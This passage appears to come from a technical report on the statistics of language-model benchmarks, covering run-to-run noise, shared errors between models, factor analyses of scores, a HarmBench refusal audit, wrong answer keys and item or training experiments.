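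*KWBench* also ran each model three times, but kept only the run with the best total and did not report how much the sets of tasks a model passed overlapped between runs. Total scores varied by only one to three percentage points between runs, but as the puzzle results show, a total can stay stable while many individual results change. KWBench's scoring may make single results especially noisy, since a model passes a task only if it meets all five mandatory criteria. A model with an independent 87% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about half the time.

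We can estimate how much noise would explain the KWBench results. The correlation between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is 0.32, so suppose that a single attempt has a reliability of 0.32, near the bottom of the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on other benchmarks. Now replace the eight leading models with eight copies of one model that passes 17.8% of tasks, the average for the eight. If the true pass rates follow a beta distribution, the type Wang found to fit other benchmarks, the expected results are:

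| Tasks passed by | Actual, eight models | Expected, eight copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 110 | 110 |
| Exactly one | 44 | 38 |
| Exactly two | 22 | 24 |
| All eight | 2 | 2 |

The match is very close. *KWBench* presents the 44 tasks that only one model passed as evidence that the models have different strengths, but eight identical models could produce nearly as many. This doesn't prove that the models are alike, because eight perfectly consistent models with different strengths could give the same counts. We would need to measure the overlap between repeat runs to tell which explanation is right.

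Huang and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each planning task, so their results have the same limitation. Results on tasks of this kind often vary considerably between runs. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested 12 models three times on 396 tasks that required software tools. Rerunning the same model in the same setup changed the outcome about 21% of the time. On average, a model solved 49.2% of tasks in a single run, 65.6% at least once in three runs, and 32.9% in all three.

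A weak model's failures can be especially misleading. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the small model Tmax-9B trailed the much larger GLM-5.2 by 17.7 percentage points on a set of command-line tasks when each had one attempt. With 32 attempts each, the gap in tasks solved at least once was only 8.0 points. The small model could therefore solve many of the tasks that seemed to separate the two, but not reliably.

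### Agreement on wrong answers

Two models that fail the same question may give the same wrong answer or different ones. The overlap in solved items doesn't capture this difference, and neither does kappa when researchers calculate it only from whether each answer is right or wrong. Measuring agreement on wrong answers can reveal similarities between models that have little to do with how many questions they get right.

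Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on HELM. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, the figures would have been 13% and 33%.

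Random choice is too low a baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two models that err independently will pick the same wrong option 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Agreement of 60% may therefore reflect tempting wrong options as well as similarities between particular models.

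Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was about five points.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure that adjusts for accuracy and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. CAPA uses kappa's formula but redefines observed and expected agreement.

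Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. Expected agreement is what that chance would be if the models were independent and each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. It equals *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(*k* − 1), where *p* and *q* are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option and *k* is the number of options in every question.

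For example, suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Both are right on 70, only the first is right on 10, only the second is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. Ordinary kappa is 0.38, whichever wrong answers they give. If each model picks one option per question, CAPA is 0.42 when they choose the same wrong answer on all 10 questions they both miss, and 0.13 when they never do.

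Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose as models became more capable, which agrees with the leaderboard results. But CAPA treats all wrong options as equally likely, so it rates two models as more similar when they choose the same wrong answer because it is more plausible than the others.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, dealt with this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They ran 38 models five times on every question from ten benchmarks. They then split the rate of shared wrong answers into two parts:

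shared wrong answers = joint failure × same-answer agreement

Joint failure is the chance that both models are wrong on a question, given that at least one is. It is the same ratio as the overlap of solved items, but computed on failures. Same-answer agreement is the chance that the models give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. In the 100-question example, at least one model misses 30 questions and both miss 10, so joint failure is 10/30, or 0.33. If the models give the same wrong answer on five of those 10, same-answer agreement is 0.5 and the rate of shared wrong answers is 5/30, or 0.17.

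For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou estimated the expected same-answer agreement from the other 36 models. A pair is therefore not counted as unusually similar for giving the same wrong answer as the others. The correction also removes similarities common to all the models, such as a mistake that is widespread on the internet. The result can therefore show whether two models are more alike than models in general, but not how alike models are overall.

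Another decomposition makes it easier to see how much correlation between errors matters. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether statements were true. Two models that wrongly accept a false statement have automatically made the same mistake, so the rate of shared error depends only on their error rates, *p* and *q*, and the correlation *r* between their errors:

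shared error = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false statements and their errors correlate at 0.36, they share errors on 9.8% of the statements. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Two models can therefore share fewer errors because they are more accurate, even if their errors are just as correlated.

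### Why models fail on the same items

The simplest explanation for shared failures is that some items are hard for every model. FrontierMath probably has many of these. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and it solved none.

Items that every model fails are sometimes hard for reasons their designers did not intend. Of the 15 planning tasks that all ten models failed in the Embodied Agent Arena, eight required the agent to sit on something. Astra got within 20 centimetres of the target and issued a sit command in five of these eight tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in seven, but the automatic check never recorded a success. The check doesn't show which condition was unmet. All eight failures may have the same cause, perhaps a detail of posture or contact, and they are weak evidence about planning ability.

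Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, looked for the causes of shared failure item by item. All 15 models missed the same five of the 305 multiple-choice questions. On two, the correct option was a "both" or "none of the above" type, which models tended to avoid. A third asked about a document the models had not been given, a fourth was ambiguous, and the fifth concerned a disputed legal doctrine. None of the five is good evidence that the models can't reason about law. Models can all fail in the same way because they lack information or because a court issued a ruling after their training data was collected.

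A wrong answer key can also make good models appear to share mistakes. Suppose a benchmark has the wrong key for 20 questions, and two models give the true answer to all of them. Both models are marked wrong on all 20, and their answers match. If both also miss 300 other questions and give the same wrong answer on a third of those, they agree on 120 of the 320 questions both are marked wrong on, or 38%. For two stronger models that both miss only 20 other questions, and also agree on a third of them, the figure is 67%. So wrong keys could explain part of the finding that accurate models agree more on their errors, even if the models' real mistakes are no more alike.

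Wrong answer keys probably don't explain most of the error that models share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The average errors of two models correlated at 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 when a few extreme questions were given less weight. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%. The remaining shared error could come from similar training data or from misleading features of the questions, and a correlation can't distinguish between these causes.

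Models trained on common data should share specific false beliefs, even when they come from different companies. The high agreement on wrong answers across companies is consistent with this, but tempting wrong options could also explain it. Tieman and Markou provide somewhat better evidence that the models themselves matter. They used how well two models' answers to open-ended prompts compressed together to measure how similar the answers were in structure. Pairs with less similar answers shared fewer wrong answers on unrelated benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Tempting options can't easily explain why some pairs share more wrong answers than others. But the average partial correlation was only −0.22, and the measure doesn't show whether the similarity came from training data, later fine-tuning or a common ancestor.

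Two models share ancestry if both were built from the same earlier model or one was built from the other. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often, and models from the same company 6.6 points more often. Both effects are small compared with the gap of nearly 30 points between average agreement and random choice. Ancestry can still be the main reason that a particular pair agrees. The closely related Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer on 97% of the HELM questions that both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87%, although no public information connects them.

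Gorbett and colleagues also found that model family had a modest effect on shared errors. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors correlated at 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate was slightly higher between families than within them. Choosing a second model from another company therefore makes its mistakes a little more independent, but choosing a more accurate one may help more.

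Some shared failures come from the way researchers run the test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that when a model answered questions independently, its errors showed no detectable tendency to occur together. They did tend to occur together when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Changing the order of the options and using new seeds would remove these effects before researchers look for explanations in training data or ancestry.

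### When low overlap means different strengths

Overlap can be low even when the weaker model solves only items that the stronger model also solves. In the earlier example of perfect nesting, the models solve 90 and 30 items, and the overlap is only 0.33. To conclude that the models have different strengths, we need to find items that each model solves more reliably than the other does.

Researchers can test this by rerunning both models on the items that only one of them solved. In the earlier example, two identical models had success rates of 25% on half the items and 75% on the other half. The items that only the first model solved will come equally from both halves, so on a second run both models will solve about 50% of them. Suppose instead that the first model has a 75% success rate on one half and 25% on the other, while the second model has the reverse. On a second run, the first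 model will solve about 70% of the items that only it solved before, and the second model about 30%. The reverse should hold for the items that only the second model solved. If just one of the models keeps its advantage, that model may simply be stronger.

In the FrontierMath results, one model probably has different strengths from the rest. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other group of runs solved, while GPT-5 solved only one such problem in twice as many runs. But ChatGPT Agent was also the only model that could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure results that a search might find, so the difference may come from the tool rather than from mathematical ability.

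On KWBench, the models' results by task type are better evidence of different strengths than their overlap of 0.32. Opus 4.6 passed half of the tasks about people whose interests conflict with those of the person they represent, while GPT-5.4 passed almost none. On strategy tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 55% and Opus 4.6 almost none. If the models differed only in a single ability, such a reversal would happen only by chance. But these two categories are among the most striking of many, and only four of the 35 tasks that Opus 4.6 alone passed were of the first type. Testing both models several times on new tasks of these two types would show whether the reversal is real.

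## Factor analysis of many models' scores

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seemed to have opposite strengths on KWBench, but a pattern seen in only two models could easily be due to chance. With results from hundreds of models, researchers can use factor analysis to estimate how few underlying abilities could account for all the correlations between items, or between total scores on whole benchmarks. In both cases, the result depends heavily on which models are included.

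### Components and factors in three tests

Suppose many models take tests of arithmetic, algebra and logic, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.5 across models:

| | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Algebra | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Logic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model. We first rescale each test to a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The squared weights must add up to 1, and because the three tests are interchangeable here, the best weight for each is 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum is then a third of the sum of all nine numbers in the table, or 6/3 = 2. This variance is the component's eigenvalue. The first component therefore explains 2/3, or 67%, of the total variance. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.5 each.

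Factor analysis instead divides each score into a part due to a shared factor and a part specific to that test, which includes noise. A test's loading measures how strongly it depends on the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, as in Spearman's argument about school subjects. Loadings of 0.71 reproduce all three correlations, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The share of a test's variance that the factor explains is the square of its loading, which is 50% for each test here. Principal components give 67% because the first component also includes some of the variance specific to individual tests.

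The fit of a single factor to three tests is poor evidence of a shared ability, because three adjustable loadings can usually reproduce three correlations exactly. With four tests, four loadings have to reproduce six correlations, so a single factor can fail to fit.

The first component's share can also be misleading. Suppose we replace the logic test with one on French wine, which is uncorrelated with the other two, and let arithmetic and algebra correlate at 0.8. The eigenvalues are then 1.8, 1 and 0.2. The first component still explains 60% of the variance, although there are now two separate abilities. The second eigenvalue is a better clue, because it has doubled from 0.5 to 1.

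The first component's share of the variance is also hard to compare between analyses that use different numbers of tests. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, its share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For unrelated tests, this is 33% with three tests and 1% with 100.

### How many factors to keep

A common rule, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component explains more variance than a single test does. But when there are few models, chance correlations can push an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, uses random data to set a higher threshold. Researchers shuffle each column of the table separately, which keeps every test's scores but breaks any link between tests, and then recalculate the eigenvalues. They repeat both steps thousands of times and keep a component only if its real eigenvalue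 exceeds 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled tables.

Krakauer applied both rules to the scores of nine language models on six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, high enough to keep the second component under the Kaiser criterion. However, shuffled data gave a cut-off of 1.92, so parallel analysis kept only the first component.

Parallel analysis can miss a real second factor when the first is very strong. With 19 models and five benchmarks, Krakauer found a first eigenvalue of 4.50, well above the cut-off of 2.06. Since the five eigenvalues must add up to 5, only 0.50 was left for the other four components, so the second could not have reached its cut-off of 1.48. The result is good evidence that the benchmarks have something in common, but little evidence about whether they also measure a second, weaker ability.

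Right-or-wrong answers to single items cause the opposite error. Two items with success rates of 90% and 30% can correlate at no more than 0.22, the same limit that applies to two models with those accuracies. Easy items therefore correlate more strongly with other easy items than with hard ones, and an ordinary factor analysis may produce an "easy" factor and a "hard" factor when there is only one ability. Tetrachoric correlations reduce this problem by assuming that each answer records whether an underlying continuous score passed a threshold, and estimating the correlation between those underlying scores.

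### The dimensions of MMLU

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) analysed each of the 57 subjects in MMLU separately. About 6,480 models per subject came from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which records the probability a model gives to the correct option. Another 79 came from Stanford's HELM, which records only whether the answer was right. The table shows the three subjects whose items had the highest average discrimination and the three with the lowest.

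| Subject | First component's share | First eigenvalue divided by second | Items with zero discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school psychology | 63.7% | 12.7 | 62 of 545 |
| High school government and politics | 62.7% | 10.8 | 5 of 193 |
| Miscellaneous | 60.5% | 10.6 | 97 of 783 |
| College mathematics | 27.6% | 3.3 | 58 of 100 |
| Abstract algebra | 25.7% | 1.7 | 46 of 100 |
| High school mathematics | 21.0% | 1.9 | 121 of 270 |

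A single ability clearly describes the psychology items better than the mathematics items, but this doesn't show that mathematics draws on more abilities. The models were mostly older open-weight ones, and among the high school mathematics items that separated them, the typical item's difficulty was 2.3 standard deviations above the average model's ability. When most models are close to guessing, small differences between their scores may reflect preferences for certain answer letters more than mathematical ability. Stronger models might produce a much larger first component on the same questions.

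The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on the type of data. Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 models and 100 items with exactly one ability. The first component explained 100% of the variance when they used each model's exact probability of success, but only 49% when they used single right-or-wrong answers. A share of 50% could therefore come from a test that measures only one ability, with ordinary random variation between attempts. The 63.7% for psychology is weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks, because nearly all of those data were probabilities. Something besides one ability must account for much of the remaining variance.

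### Answer preferences as a second dimension

In Luo and colleagues' maps of BIG-Bench Hard, items with the same correct answer lay close together, which suggests that a second dimension can reflect models' preference for a particular answer. The clearest case is Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth. One model, BgGPT, got all 122 items right whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the reverse. Both models could have got their totals, 49% and 51%, without reading the questions, so the similar scores aren't good evidence of similar reasoning ability. A third model, calme, got over 90% right in both groups.

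Luo and colleagues then estimated how much such tendencies contributed to each model's overall score. A version of Phi-3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 3,253 and 3,239 of 5,761 items correctly, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right, a kappa of only 0.24. When the researchers removed the estimated answer tendencies from the scores, Phi-3 fell from 396th to 814th among 1,348 models and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 344th to 97th.

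The adjusted ranking may not be better. In a separate experiment with 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared scores based on option letters with scores based on the full text of the options, which are less affected by letter preferences. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 before the adjustment and 0.88 after. If the adjustment had removed only an irrelevant preference, the rankings should have agreed more closely.

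Answer tendencies also don't explain all the differences between models. Luo and colleagues held out some of 100 models' responses and predicted them with a statistical model that allowed for each model's tendencies on each task. The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the actual results was 70%. Adding the map's distances between models and items raised this to 72%. The improvement was small, but it appeared in all ten repetitions.

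### A single scale that hid falling truthfulness

When a test measures several things, fitting one ability to it can produce a score that moves in the wrong direction. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found such a case while developing the method in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, which chooses easier or harder items depending on how well a model is doing. They first fitted one ability scale to six benchmarks together, using results from 102 language models. One of the benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. During the training of Amber-6.7B, whose developers published many intermediate versions, the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell while its estimated ability on that benchmark rose.

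This can happen because the two-parameter model weights items by discrimination. For a given set of items, estimated ability depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items a model got right. Suppose a model's new version gains one correct answer on an item with a discrimination of 2 and loses three on items with a discrimination of 0.5. It has two fewer correct answers, but its weighted sum rises by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so its estimated ability goes up. Hofmann and colleagues explain that the shared scale gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend across benchmarks, which hid the decline.

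After the switch to a separate scale for each benchmark, adding two to five abilities did not consistently improve the fit, and a single scale was useful. With only ten randomly chosen items, estimated ability predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same type with an average error of 14 places, compared with 20 for plain accuracy. Discrimination weights can therefore improve a score when the items mostly share an ability, but can distort it when they don't.

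### An audit of a harmful-refusal benchmark

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusing harmful requests is a single measurable tendency. They began with four datasets from HELM Safety, a public comparison of language models. On three, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, leaving too few failures to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67% and usable results for 81 models on 398 items.

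HarmBench consists of 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid 20% of the results, fitted statistical models to the rest, and compared how well they predicted the hidden results. The table shows each statistical model's score as the typical probability it assigned to a hidden result.

| Statistical model | Typical probability given to the actual result |
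|---|---|
| One ability, Rasch | 72% |
| One ability, two-parameter | 63% |
| One ability, with an allowance for guessing | 72% |
| Three abilities, one per item type | 77% |

The two-parameter figure is an unfair standard because the two-parameter model probably overfitted the data from the 81 models or reached a poor solution. It predicts much worse than the Rasch model, even though the Rasch model is just the special case in which all discriminations are equal. The fair comparison is between 72% and 77%, and that gap appeared in all five random splits of the data.

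Most of the separation comes from the copyright items. The tendencies to refuse direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while refusal on copyright items correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on what it memorised in training, so a model that can't recall a song's lyrics will pass the item without refusing. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only by about one percentage point. A HarmBench score without those items would be much closer to a measure of one tendency.

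The audit also compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had the same estimated refusal ability. The two developers' models differed on 13 items when matched on a single scale, but on only one when matched separately on each item type. Apparent differences between developers on single questions may therefore come from averaging different kinds of request into one score. But the researchers had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic, and matching within a type could also hide real differences between the developers.

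### Finding faulty questions

A wrong answer key can make an item correlate negatively with the total score. Suppose a question has four options, strong models choose the true answer 90% of the time and weak models 40% of the time, and both spread their errors evenly over the other three options. If the key marks one of those three as correct, the strong models score 3% and the weak ones 20%, because weak models choose that option more often. If half the models are strong, the correlation between success on the item and being a strong model is 0.52 with the right key and −0.26 with the wrong one. Researchers can therefore use negative correlations to search for wrong keys.

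*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong and colleagues, 2025) used statistics of this kind to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks for experts to check. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions had problems. Hofmann and colleagues provide indirect support. Their method avoids items with low discrimination, and its 100-item tests from MMLU contained an average of 0.01 questions that human reviewers had marked as mislabelled, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

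Low discrimination is much weaker evidence of a fault than these results might suggest. Takayama and Shimizu estimated a discrimination of zero for 3,697 of MMLU's 14,042 items, or 26%. Their method did not allow negative values, so items with wrong answer keys would end up at zero. Sound items that were too hard for nearly all the models would also end up there, which probably explains why 58 of the 100 college mathematics items did.

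Discrimination can also change when a question is translated. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Between languages, the average rank correlation was 0.48 for the items' difficulties but only 0.10 for their discriminations. Estimates from two halves of the models agreed well within each language, so noise doesn't explain the difference. A problem that fails to separate strong models from weak ones in one language may separate them well in another, and the translation may be at fault.

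A more basic limitation is that the search for negative correlations assumes, as Truong and colleagues state, that the total score measures one ability. Suppose a test has 90 arithmetic items and 10 wine items, and the models that are better at arithmetic happen to be worse at wine. The total mostly reflects arithmetic, so even well-written wine items will correlate negatively with it. The same would happen to truthfulness questions that models get wrong more often as they improve elsewhere. Deleting such items would make the benchmark look more coherent by removing the evidence that it measured two abilities. It is safer to calculate the correlations within groups of items meant to test the same thing, and to delete an item only after someone has read it and found a fault.

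### General factors across whole benchmarks

Total scores contain much less noise than single answers, so studies of whole benchmarks usually find stronger correlations. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, including school mathematics, common-sense reasoning and several MMLU subjects. Scores tended to correlate positively, and a general factor fitted the data well. According to Krakauer, this factor explained about 66% of the variance. In people, a general factor usually explains between 40% and 50%.

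Ilić and Gignac chose the tests to represent four narrower abilities: reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing. Besides the general factor, they found one narrower factor, which combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. Models with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored higher on both factors, with diminishing returns. Model size is therefore one possible reason the tests correlate, in addition to the competing explanations proposed for the general factor in people. Ilić and Gignac call the general factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or learned expertise.

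Epoch AI has also found strong correlations between benchmarks, with medians of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 both within and across categories. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) named the second component after Anthropic's Claude models, which tended to be good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. This component could reflect a real difference between abilities, or it could reflect one company's training priorities, which several related models would share.

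Krakauer used fewer models but grouped them by release date. On four benchmarks (MMLU, two mathematics tests and a programming test), the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 80% among seven models from the next six months and 64% among four models released after that. Krakauer interprets this as a general factor declining as developers began to specialise, for example by building reasoning models.

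The 64% is almost no evidence of a shared ability, because with four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average by chance. The mean correlation between benchmarks in this last period was 0.43, and Fisher's confidence interval for a single correlation of that size over four models runs from −0.91 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis can't be applied to so few models and calls the result descriptive.

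A second comparison, which adds a science benchmark, is somewhat better. The first component explained 92% of the variance in the first period and 77% in the second, with seven models in each. Specialisation could explain the fall, but so could models becoming more similar in overall strength. Suppose each of five benchmark scores is the sum of a shared strength with a variance of 4 and a specific part with a variance of 1. The benchmarks then correlate at 0.8 and the first component explains 84% of the variance. If the standard deviation of the shared strength halves, but each benchmark still depends on it in the same way, the shared variance falls to 1, the correlations fall to 0.5 and the first component explains 60%.

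Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained after removing the first component. Seven of the ten were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but the negative correlations are mostly a result of the arithmetic. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to the first component, each model's remainders must add up to nearly zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark requires negative remainders on others. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be about −1/4. The exceptions are more informative. The correlations of 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 0.53 between school mathematics and programming, suggest two narrower groups of abilities.

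### Old and new models in one table

As the four successive models showed, general progress can make unrelated abilities correlate, and the effect can be large. Suppose arithmetic and wine knowledge are unrelated within each generation of models, with a standard deviation of 1. The old generation averages −2 on both and the new one averages 2. When we pool the generations, the difference between them adds a variance of 4 to each ability, all of it shared. The correlation between arithmetic and wine knowledge becomes 4/5, or 0.8, and the first component explains 90% of the variance in the two scores. Within either generation it would explain 50%, the lowest value possible for two scores.

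Krakauer checked for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model lay above or below the line. For 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive. So general improvement over time explains part of the general factor but not most of it. The correction is incomplete because companies release large and small models in the same month, and the large ones tend to lie above the line on every benchmark. If progress speeds up or slows down, models released around the same time will also tend to lie on the same side of the line across benchmarks.

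Krakauer describes the 77% as comparable to Ilić and Gignac's 66%, but the figures are based on different numbers of tests. Assuming equal correlations between tests, 77% on five benchmarks corresponds to an average correlation of 0.71, and 66% on 12 tests to about 0.63. People's scores on a wide range of mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. These higher correlations among models don't show that models have a more general intelligence than people. A leaderboard that includes both tiny and very large models probably covers a wider range of ability than a typical sample of people, and a wider range raises every correlation.

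### Related models and missing scores

Many models on a leaderboard are altered copies of others, so they are not independent cases. Suppose a table's 500 models are 50 slightly altered copies of each of 10 originals, and two benchmarks correlate at 0.5. Fisher's 95% interval would be 0.43 to 0.56 if all 500 models were independent, but it is −0.19 to 0.86 for the 10 originals. Parallel analysis has the same problem. It shuffles the scores within each column, which removes the similarity between related models and makes the cut-off for keeping factors too low. A peculiarity shared by one popular model and its copies can then pass as a factor.

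On MMLU's government and politics questions, Takayama and Shimizu found that models with similar average scores fell into separate bands of estimated ability. One band consisted mainly of models derived from Mistral, which suggests that descendants of one model share strengths and weaknesses across items.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to remove related models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those with nearly identical scores, then those with similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. The general factor was nearly the same in this sample as in two larger ones of 1,599 and 2,415 models. This is reassuring, but models with different names can still have the same ancestor, so all three samples could include related models. Hofmann and colleagues excluded every fine-tuned, merged or distilled model on the same leaderboard, which left 102.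 Repeating the analysis with one model per family would test the general factor more strictly.

Missing scores also mean that each correlation comes from a different group of models. Krakauer's table has 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 246 of its 546 cells are filled. Early models have no scores on later benchmarks, and developers stopped reporting older benchmarks for new models. The programming test HumanEval correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and Krakauer suggests that programming and advanced knowledge are nearly independent. But only recent models have MMLU-Pro scores, and the best of them are close to the maximum on HumanEval. We'd expect a correlation near zero from such a narrow range, even if both tests depend on the same ability.

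## Experiments that change the items, the training or the effort allowed

Factor analysis compares models that differ in size, training data and release date, so it can't show which of these differences makes their scores rise together. An experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. If two items draw on the same ability, changing that ability in a single model should change its success on both.

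In the example of the two generations of models, arithmetic and wine scores correlated at 0.8 only because the newer generation was better at both. A researcher could train one copy of a model on arithmetic and another on an equal amount of unrelated text, then test both copies on both subjects. If the arithmetic training improves arithmetic but not wine, a shared ability becomes a less likely explanation for the correlation. If it improves both, a shared ability is one explanation, but the training may also have taught the model something trivial, such as writing answers in the format the grader expects.

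The size of each change can also help distinguish mutualism from a single common factor. In the mutualism simulation, where skills helped one another grow, extra resources for one skill raised that skill six times as much as any other. An increase in a single common factor would instead raise every score in proportion to its loading on that factor.

Researchers can't adjust an ability directly, but they can change an item's wording, the training data, the length of the answer or the model's parameters. Each of these changes can affect success in several ways.

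### Renaming the files in one task

Kwa and colleagues modified an HCAST task in which an agent searches a set of folders for a fact. The original prompt asked how many tasks the best agent had completed according to "the AR report". In the new version, every folder's name was a random number and the files had names like "final" and "my_file". The new prompt told the agent to look in one of the documents in a particular folder and did not mention the AR report.

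People took 53 minutes on the new version, up from 24. If success rates fell with task length at the rate typical of METR's agents, an agent that succeeds 34% of the time on a 24-minute task would succeed 21% of the time on a 53-minute one. But o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

The old prompt seems to explain this. With that prompt, o1 often searched the files for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, o1 searched more broadly and found the document more often. People presumably lost time because they could no longer use the file names to decide what to open.

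Kwa and colleagues changed the prompt and the file names together, so we can't tell how much each change mattered. The new names alone might have made the task harder for o1 as well. Testing all four combinations of old and new prompts and names would separate the two effects.

The results are also noisy. The experiment used about 100 runs. If half were on each version, the 95% interval for the rise of 16 percentage points is −3 to 35. The researchers tried several modifications and this was the most notable, which makes a chance result more likely. The human times are uncertain because only one person did each version. METR's estimate of the noise implies that the second person would take at least 2.2 times as long as the first in about a quarter of such comparisons, even if the versions were equally hard.

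The recorded behaviour is better evidence than the percentages. It shows that o1 sometimes failed the original item because it searched for the wrong name without success and then guessed, not because it couldn't find or understand the report. One task can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates how a small change to an item could make it harder for people and easier for a model.

### Fine-tuning on one level of difficulty

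Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, changed the training instead. They used the Rasch model to rank the items in six benchmarks by difficulty, from the answers of 4,354 to 5,870 language models per benchmark. They divided each benchmark into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned a model on one bin and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

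The ranking was reliable. Using only a quarter of the models gave almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. Two newer models that were not used in the ranking also did worse on the harder bins.

Training mostly helped on items close in difficulty to the training items. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but much worse on the harder half. On BIG-Bench Hard, models trained on the hardest bins did worse on easy items than before training. Training made almost no difference on ARC, a set of school science questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training helped the Qwen models at several difficulty levels but mostly did not help the Llama models.

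If each benchmark measured one ability and training raised it, success should rise at every level of difficulty, but by different amounts. Raising ability by half a unit on the Rasch scale lifts a success rate of 50% to 62%, but a rate of 90% to 94% and a rate of 10% to 15%. Small gains on distant bins are therefore weak evidence against a shared ability. The losses on easy items are stronger evidence, because an increase in a single ability can't cause them.

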